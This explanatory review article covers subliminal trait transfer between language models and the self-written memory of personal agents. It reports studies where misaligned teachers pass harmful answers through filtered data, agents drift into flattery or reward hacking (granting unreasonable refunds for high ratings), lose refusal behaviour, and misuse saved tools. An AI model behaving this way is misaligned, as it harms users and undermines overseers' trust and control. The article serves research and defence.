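In subliminal learning, a model takes on a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data has no visible connection to that trait. This can happen in a single generation, whereas model collapse builds up over many. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the trait can be harmless or harmful, and the model doesn't necessarily get worse at its tasks. Tests of accuracy and variety could therefore miss the trait.

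Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Their study appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### Owls and lists of numbers

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. The researchers told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued thousands of short lists of numbers, such as 145, 267, 389.
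3. Software discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the model without the owl prompt, on these lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The original model chose owls about 12% of the time, and the student about 60%. A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher without the owl prompt, showed no such rise. Preferences also passed through Python code and step-by-step maths solutions, though the effect was strongest with number lists.

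In another version, the researchers first fine-tuned the teacher on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on many other topics. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students. Hughes' article about the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from one of the study's harmful answers. Maths solutions from a misaligned teacher also passed on the trait, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions and had a judge remove suspicious ones.

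The lists didn't seem to contain a code for "owl" that any model could read. A model that saw them in its prompt, without training on them, didn't take on the preference. Training on them also mostly failed to pass on the preference when teacher and student came from different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights, were an exception.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the animal result and extended it to politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

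### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a copy to imitate a teacher can't move it away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data. The proof is short if the copy learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ for input $x$, and let $L(\theta)$ measure how far the model is from the trait. Teacher and student both start from $\theta_0$. The teacher acquires the trait through a small step that lowers $L$:

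$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta, \qquad \Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta$. If the student reduces half the squared difference on inputs from any collection $D$, with learning rate $\eta$, its first step is

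$$\delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta\right].$$

This changes the student's distance from the trait by

$$L(\theta_0+\delta) - L(\theta_0) \approx -\Delta\cdot\delta \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\right] \le 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the trait or, to this level of approximation, stays where it is. It stays only if the new trait doesn't change the teacher's outputs on $D$. The argument applies even when $D$ has nothing to do with owls.

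For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its output on number tasks is $a+b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. The teacher raises $a$ to 1, so its number output becomes 1. A student copy is trained only to match this number output, which doesn't show which weight changed. Gradient descent raises both equally, to 0.5, so the student's liking for owls rises to 0.5 as well. In a model with different starting weights, liking for owls might depend on $-a$ instead, and the same training would make the student like owls less.

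Cloud and colleagues also showed this with a small image network. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to imitate teacher outputs that had no role in recognising digits. It could then recognise more than half of real handwritten digits, but a student with different starting weights couldn't.

The theorem covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. Real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the theorem can't predict how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but the owl teacher only had a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, for such teachers, the prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to make a similar shift without the prompt.

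If an agent trains on all of its own current answers, teacher and student are identical, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the student has nothing new to pick up. The risk arises when the model that wrote the data differs from the one that trains on it. Suppose developers discover that last month's updates taught an agent to flatter its user. They restore the earlier weights but train them on the itineraries the agent wrote last month, which look good. The restored agent starts from nearly the same weights as the flattering one, so training on the itineraries could bring back some of the flattery.

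### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Three studies from 2026 give different pictures of when subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on fine-tuning with small adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it without adapters and between different models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait affects others. Their methods differed:

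| | Main models | How the teacher got its trait | How the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, both chat models | System prompt | LoRA at many ranks, and full fine-tuning |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have had no chat training | Fine-tuning | Mostly LoRA, with some full fine-tuning |
| Zhao and Zhong | Five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | System prompt | LoRA at rank 8 |

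In Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, the effect was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
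| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students were trained with Qwen's default prompt, which includes the model's name. When the researchers removed this prompt before asking about animals, the rank-8 student named cats in 2.6% of answers instead of 39.0%. Switching off the adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen" also removed most of the effect.

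However, Tang and colleagues passed on a preference to Pythia-160M by changing all of its weights with plain gradient descent. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't always require LoRA, though a result from a 160-million-parameter model is weak evidence about one with 7 billion.

For Qwen itself, the rank pattern seems to come largely from the training settings. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate at every rank and 10,000 examples per teacher. Low ranks pass on the preference when the learning rate is higher. High ranks and full fine-tuning need much more data, and full fine-tuning of Qwen does pass on the preference with up to a million examples.

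Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too strong, but Nief and colleagues' evidence that it is fragile still stands. That fragility also makes the Ministral result harder to interpret. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained all three models with the same rank and learning rate, so Ministral may be resistant or may just need other settings. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

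Even if the effect occurred only with LoRA, personal agents with a separate adapter for each user would still be exposed to it.

### Must the two models share anything?

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then wrote number lists, and the student trained on those lists. They measured how much more probability the student gave to the animal's name than a matched control did, and counted a run as a clear success if the student's probability was higher than that of every control.

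| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Successes were more common than chance would predict in every row, so shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. This contradicts the stronger reading of the theorem, that different starting weights prevent the effect completely. It is consistent with the theorem itself, which gives a condition under which a copy can't move away from the trait and doesn't cover other models.

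The size of the gains still supports Cloud and colleagues' concern about copies. The typical gain from a successful transfer was about 44 times as large between identical models as between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after so much training that the student's general language ability had suffered, which a developer would probably notice.

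The results were different with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as in OpenClaw-RL. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher made from a different model had a stronger effect than one made from the student's own base model.

This version is easier to explain because, although the training text never mentions bears, the teacher gives the word "bear" extra probability even where it doesn't belong, and the student learns from that. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, the effect fell sharply. A little remained between identical models, and almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Using only the teacher's most likely tokens, as developers sometimes do to save computing power, didn't prevent the transfer, which was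 strongest with the top 5 to 30 tokens.

Earlier and later versions of one model can also differ in how well they pass traits on and how easily they acquire them. Tang and colleagues found versions of Pythia that were good at the first but poor at the second. So a developer who trains a model on its own output and sees no effect can't conclude that the same output is safe for a later version.

### The student may learn a neighbouring trait

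Zhao and Zhong gave teachers 30 preferences in each of several categories, such as colours, cities and animals, and measured how each teacher changed the student's answers about all 30. For teacher trait $z$ and possible answer $z'$, their measure is the average over questions $q$ of

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}.$$

Suppose training on data from a teacher that favours emerald raises the student's probability of answering "emerald" from 1% to 2% and that of "green" from 10% to 25%. The gains in natural-log probability are 0.69 and 0.92, so the student has moved further towards green. Zhao and Zhong saw this pattern in an experiment with such a teacher. Related traits tended to rise together in all 30 combinations of model, data type and training method that they tested.

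The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 tests. If the gains were random, this would have happened in only about 3% of tests, because each trait was compared with 29 others.

These results include Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning. The two findings are compatible because Nief and colleagues counted answers that named the animal. If an animal's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the gain is large on Zhao and Zhong's measure, but the model would still hardly ever name that animal.

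Developers who test only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a change. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine, and students of teachers that preferred dragonflies often liked bees. If habits such as flattery transfer in the same way, a student might become too reluctant to criticise plans without openly praising anyone. However, these experiments tested only simple preferences. Nature Asia lists the same limitation in its summary of the original study and calls for research on more complex traits.

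It would help to know, before training a student, what it will pick up. Zhao and Zhong recorded how a teacher's prompt shifted its internal activity, then added a fraction of that shift to the activity of an untrained student. The resulting changes in the student's answers correlated with those from real training at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the setting. This supports the steering-vector explanation, but the lower correlations are too weak for a safety check. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also concludes that no method yet predicts transfer reliably.

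### Checking where the data came from

Reading the training data isn't enough to detect a trait being passed on, even when the data consists of ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked an animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. One language model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a second disagreed with only about 2% of those the first had accepted. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases still named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for wolves and elephants were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant.

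Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins bullies. The teachers' faithful paraphrases of these insults raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. So asking the agent itself to reword its logs wouldn't clean them. They didn't test rewording by an unrelated model.

Statistical checks have had mixed results. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Tang and colleagues found that the frequency of each number accounted for much of the effect in Pythia. Random numbers drawn with the teacher's frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect there, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that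 tracing the trait back to particular training examples doesn't reliably filter it out.

Other defences change the training:

- **A different base model.** This greatly weakens the effect when the student trains on sampled numbers, as Tang and colleagues' gains of 35.3 and 0.8 points show. It gives no consistent protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.
- **A different system prompt.** Removing Qwen's default prompt hid the preference for cats, but the trained weights were still there, and the preference could return with the prompt. Testers should therefore use the prompt that the agent will have in normal use.
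- **Several teachers.** Zhao and Zhong's experiments suggest that combining opposed traits can make transfer more specific. They weren't testing a defence, so this is no evidence that mixing teachers removes a trait.
- **Limits on the update.** *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a KL penalty during fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks the trait without harming task performance and without requiring developers to know the trait in advance. That would be a real advance if it also works for complex traits, since some earlier methods needed to know what to look for.

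Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of the data and testing the model that wrote it. Testing the model is often easier than searching the text, because a preference for owls, for example, will usually show up in the model's answers when it is asked directly. But developers have to ask the right questions, and the answers don't fully predict what the model will pass on. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, two kinds of teacher showed about the same preference for bears, but one passed on much less of it. The teachers differed only in whether their training documents mentioned bears near the beginning or the end.

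It would therefore be useful to record the version of the weights, the adapter and the full prompt behind each of a personal agent's outputs, including any notes about the user. Those notes can give an ordinary copy a trait that it might pass on when it acts as a teacher. If one user's notes mention her favourite politician, for example, training a shared model on her agent's rail bookings might give that model the same preference. None of these experiments tested this, but van der Weijden and colleagues' politician result makes it plausible.

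With such records, the developers who restored their agent's earlier weights could remove all the flattering version's outputs from the training data and keep the parts of the logs that the agent didn't write.

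## Agents that learn by writing their own memory

An agent with fixed weights can still learn by writing notes after each task and reading the relevant ones before the next. Some agents also save skills, such as instructions for a task or small programs they can run again. The agent can use a new lesson straight away, without training. But a wrong note can affect every task for which the agent retrieves it, and the new notes the agent writes after those tasks.

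### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, present a method of this kind called PAHF. They write $M_t^*$ for the user's hidden preferences at task $t$ and $\hat{M}_t$ for the agent's written estimate of them. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and $a_t^*$ is the best action under the hidden preferences. The aim is to minimise the number of mistakes over $T$ tasks,

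$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_t^*],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each task has three steps:

1. The agent searches its notes about this user. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks a question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and the answer.
3. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If so, the agent rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no note is similar enough.

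The questions help when the agent has no note about something, such as what time the user likes to travel, but not when a note is out of date. If the notes say she likes early trains but she has since had a baby, the agent sees nothing ambiguous and doesn't ask. It can learn of the change only from a correction after the booking.

Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of mistakes. If a share $\gamma$ of tasks is ambiguous, preferences change $K$ times, and the agent asks $k$ questions per ambiguous task, each with $m$ equally likely answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

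$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

For example, suppose 80 of 400 tasks are ambiguous. Ignoring the constant factor, one question with four possible answers leaves about 20 mistakes, two such questions leave 5, and three changes of preference add 3 more. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that a single correction reveals everything that has changed. A new baby could change which trains, hotels and restaurants the user prefers, and the agent might get each wrong once.

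In the experiments, language models played the part of 40 people who had a household robot and 20 online shoppers. The agents learned one set of preferences and took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agents learned the new ones and took a second test. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly.

| | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
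|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

With the robot, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than the one without memory, because it relied on outdated notes and rarely asked about them. Corrections alone produced most of the gain in every test. Adding questions mainly reduced how many mistakes the agent made while learning.

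The simulated users gave useful corrections when the agent made mistakes. Real people often won't, judging by the 5% rating rate for OpenHands, so a wrong note can remain for a long time.

### What a verdict and a correction can teach

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback. Its agents served simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. A program checked whether the database was correct at the end. Each agent started with an empty memory, attempted 97 tasks four times, and wrote notes after each conversation.

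One version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could note what to avoid but not what to do instead. Another version also received a correction after each failure, which listed the actions that would have solved the task but didn't explain them. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
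| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | not tested |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 39.7% |

These averages include the first attempt, when the agents had little to draw on. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. With verdicts alone, Mistral Large went from 5 to 14.

Corrections helped much more than verdicts on tasks the agent couldn't solve without memory. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. However, after solving a task with verdicts alone, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. This may be because the tasks it could solve without corrections were easier to repeat.

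Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did not simply memorise answers to tasks they had already seen, because every conversation was different and the notes contained general rules of the form "when this happens, do that". But these rules seem to have had a narrow use. By the last tasks of the first round, an agent's memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet its first-attempt results were about the same as without memory. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule. A personal agent that has handled one trip to Lyon might therefore handle a second one better, but do no better on a first trip to Oslo.

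The feedback was also always right, and the researchers ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

### Learning from what happens on the screen

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco learns from whether she uses a suggestion, dismisses it or asks for help that it hadn't offered. The researchers also mention edits to a draft as possible feedback, but the learning procedure they describe doesn't use them directly.

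If Coco learned only from reactions to its suggestions, it could avoid dismissals by staying silent, much as Composer avoided bad edits by asking questions. So the system also looks back for moments when the user seemed stuck or kept repeating an operation, and treats these as missed opportunities.

Coco always keeps a written memory of what it has observed. To change how it decides, it can either rewrite its own prompt or train a LoRA adapter. The researchers compared these options on recorded computer tasks, with a language model playing four users who wanted different amounts of help. They scored the agent by

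$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c},$$

where $a$ is the number of helpful offers, $b$ the number of unwanted ones and $c$ the number of missed opportunities. An agent with one helpful offer, four unwanted ones and four misses scores 0.2, and one with four of each scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the four users.

| Model | No adaptation | Rewritten prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
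| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Rewriting the prompt worked better than updating the weights for two of the three models. Like the near tie between OpenClaw-RL and memory systems for single users, this suggests that weight updates have no general advantage for simple preferences. The adapted agents also interrupted more often. With a rewritten prompt, Qwen-3.5-9B's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%.

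Ten people then used Coco for a week, with prompt rewriting only. An approximate version of the same score, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. When one of the researchers used Coco for a separate week, it first learned to offer help when the word "TODO" appeared on the screen, and later to stay silent when the researcher was only reading the document. The user study is small, and its score misses occasions when people wanted help but didn't ask. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from people getting used to Coco.

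### How a wrong note appears to confirm itself

The examples so far depend on feedback to correct wrong notes. Without it, an agent can create its own evidence for a mistake:

1. The user turns down a 7:30 train because she has a dentist's appointment that morning. The agent writes, "She doesn't take trains before 10."
2. For her next three trips, the agent offers only trains after 10, and she picks one each time.
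3. The agent reviews its records, finds three late trains and no early ones, and writes, "She always travels after 10."

Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a user refuses early trains, and assumes that she otherwise picks a late train half the time. By Bayes' rule, three late trains raise its estimate to 67%, 80% and then 89%. The estimate should have stayed at 50%, because the agent offered her only late trains. It could avoid this error by recording which trains it had offered, and it could test its note about her preference by sometimes including an early one.

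Even if the first note were deleted, the agent could infer the same rule again from the three trips. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tried keeping only the records of what happened and whether it worked. For each new task, the agent wrote guidance when this seemed useful, then threw it away.

They tested this with three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in simulated environments. After ten rounds of learning, the average success rates were:

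| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules it had inferred | 49.0% |
| Rules and records | 49.3% |
| Records, used directly | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Stored rules were still better than no memory in all nine combinations of model and environment. But keeping the guidance instead of discarding it reduced Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

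These results support caution about storing rules, but they don't prove that repeated errors caused the losses. Old rules may have been a poor fit for new tasks, and the direct evidence that errors were repeated is a correlation between earlier and later rules. Discarding the guidance also wouldn't fix the train example, since the misleading records would remain.

Sometimes the agent misunderstands its mistake from the start. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to retry them in a different order. The paper proposes having other models write the lesson and saving it only if every reviewer agrees. This should help if the reviewers know the rule, but copies of the agent may share its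 misunderstanding.

Moving the notes elsewhere in the prompt doesn't seem to help. In tests of web-browsing agents in *The Compliance Trap* (2026), misleading memory caused similar damage whether it appeared as an instruction, a tool's output or part of a page. The harm built up over many steps, so a test of single actions could miss it.

### Errors in a memory that only grows

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that keeps adding its answers to a memory store and never deletes anything. They invented a company and gave the agent ten records of one of the company's financial figures. In the main experiment, nine of the records contained the same false figure, with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure and saved its answer.

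If the store has $n$ records, a share $f$ of them is false, and the agent's next answer is false with probability $g$, the expected share after that answer is

$$f + \frac{g-f}{n+1}.$$

Errors therefore tend to spread when the agent repeats them more often than they occur in the store. The agent was also more likely to repeat the false figure when more of the records it read contained that figure, so the store usually ended up mostly right or mostly wrong. Of 220 runs with five models, 39 ended mostly right, 173 mostly wrong and 8 in between, so an average over the runs would describe almost none of them.

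Checking facts early helped most. When the researchers used a fixed number of verified answers at the start of a run, 20% of runs ended mostly wrong, compared with 33% when they spread the answers evenly, 40% when they saved them for the end and 47% when they used none. This is partly because the store is smaller early on, so true records dilute the false ones more. Adding ten true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 45%. Adding ten to a store of 160 that is also 90% false lowers it only to 85%.

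Accepting new records only if they agreed with the majority made things worse. When most of the records in the store were false at the start, this rule kept out corrections, and the share of false records rose to about 99% for every model. Marking which records the agent had written itself made no difference unless the mark also indicated which ones were true.

The effect was weaker for facts the models already knew. When every record they read was false, the models repeated the error 71% of the time for real facts they knew poorly and 41% of the time for those they knew well. A personal agent has no prior knowledge of when its user likes to travel, so her preferences are probably more like the poorly known facts. Still, most agents retrieve the notes most similar to the request instead of choosing them at random. Retrieving by similarity cut the share of runs that ended mostly wrong by 50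 percentage points when one record in ten was false, but raised that share by about 7 points when nine in ten were false.

Errors don't have to take over if the agent can replace old notes, as PAHF does. *RoMeRL* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If at most a share $\gamma$ of correct entries goes wrong in each period, and at least a share $\lambda$ of wrong entries gets corrected, the long-run share of wrong entries is at most

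$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda}.$$

For example, if 2% of correct notes become wrong each month and the user corrects 18% of the wrong ones, no more than 10% of the notes will be wrong in the long run. If she never corrects anything, the formula gives no useful limit.

### Answers that narrow when an agent reads its own documents

Even accurate notes can make an agent repeat itself. Druck and Smith, of the marketing company Graphite, simulated what happens when a model answers a question from web pages, turns its answer into an article and then finds that article when it answers again. They ran the simulation on 1,019 questions, such as which video games are the best, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

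A question counted as collapsed when ten answers all named the same things, or when all the answers compared were paraphrases of each other. This happened by the end of 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, but not in control runs without the model's own articles. In the most realistic version, where the articles competed with the original pages in a search, between 74% and 83% of questions collapsed, depending on the model and the type of question.

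On questions about products, places and similar topics, replacing a single source with the model's own article raised the share of collapsed answers from 3% to 23%. Replacing every source at once raised it to 29%. The models also cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the sources, even after the researchers controlled for quality. This resembles self-preference in model judges.

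Luck partly determined which answers survived, since repeating the simulation for the same question gave different winners. So if a personal agent saves a list of five restaurants in Lyon and finds that list the next time, its user might get the same five for years for no good reason. The simulations may overstate this risk because nobody published anything new while they ran, whereas a real search would also find new reviews.

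### Losing safe behaviour through memory and tools

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent causes while improving itself. In one experiment, a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving the strategies that worked. With these strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

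An agent can also learn from its memory to aim for good ratings instead of good results. In a simulation, a customer-service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and noted that refunds led to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. This is reward hacking without training, because the agent learned what earned approval from its own notes.

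To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases, each with a misleading history. In one, a medical agent's memory showed that reassurance and breathing exercises had pleased earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with such memories, and none were unsafe without them. Because the cases were designed to mislead, this figure doesn't estimate how often unsafe responses occur in everyday use.

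Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the unsafe share to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Saved tools caused a different problem. A program that is safe for one task may be unsafe for the next. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the saved tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

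The researchers also tested agents that had trained their own weights and found that they became less safe gradually rather than suddenly. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Neither writing memory nor training weights therefore protects an agent's original safety training by itself.

### Agents that learn from one another

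Agents that share their notes can also spread both mistakes and useful lessons to each other. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when Tablan and colleagues gave it Claude Sonnet 5's finished memory. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral Large's memory, from 24.8% to 31.4%. Both memories came from verified corrections for the same 97 tasks, which made sharing unusually safe and useful.

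Agents that choose what to learn from others seem to benefit less. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could read and build on skills other agents had written, but reading them used tokens from a fixed budget. The groups did no better than agents that learned alone with the same budget.

Agreement within a group also isn't good evidence that a note is right. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 2 to 32 agents choose names for an object while remembering their last ten interactions. No name earns a reward, so if a group agrees on one, its members have only copied each other. Personal agents that exchange restaurant tips could similarly settle on a favourite that none of their users has tried.

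### Can the user read it, undo it and keep it private?

Notes and rewritten prompts are in plain language, unlike adapters, and Coco's developers recommend letting users inspect, edit and reset what the agent has learned. None of these studies tested whether people notice when a note is wrong. A user can easily check "She doesn't take trains before 10" but might not see the danger in "Reassurance leads to high ratings."

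Restoring an old adapter brings back the exact earlier weights but removes everything the agent has learned since, whereas a user can change notes one at a time. PAHF's tests show that an agent can replace outdated notes when simulated users correct it, but not whether deleting a note after months of use also removes its effects. To remove those effects, the agent would have to record which notes it had read before each task, so that it could give less weight to, for example, trips it had booked using a wrong note.

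Privacy depends more on where the model runs than on where the lessons are stored. A note on the user's own computer still reaches the model's provider if the agent adds it to a prompt for an online model. An adapter on a company's server may also contain private information. PAHF keeps each user's notes separate. In Coco's user study, a 9-billion-parameter model watched the screen and learned on a single consumer graphics card, without sending the screen contents elsewhere. The study didn't test whether an attacker could extract private information from Coco's memory, for example through instructions hidden on a web page.
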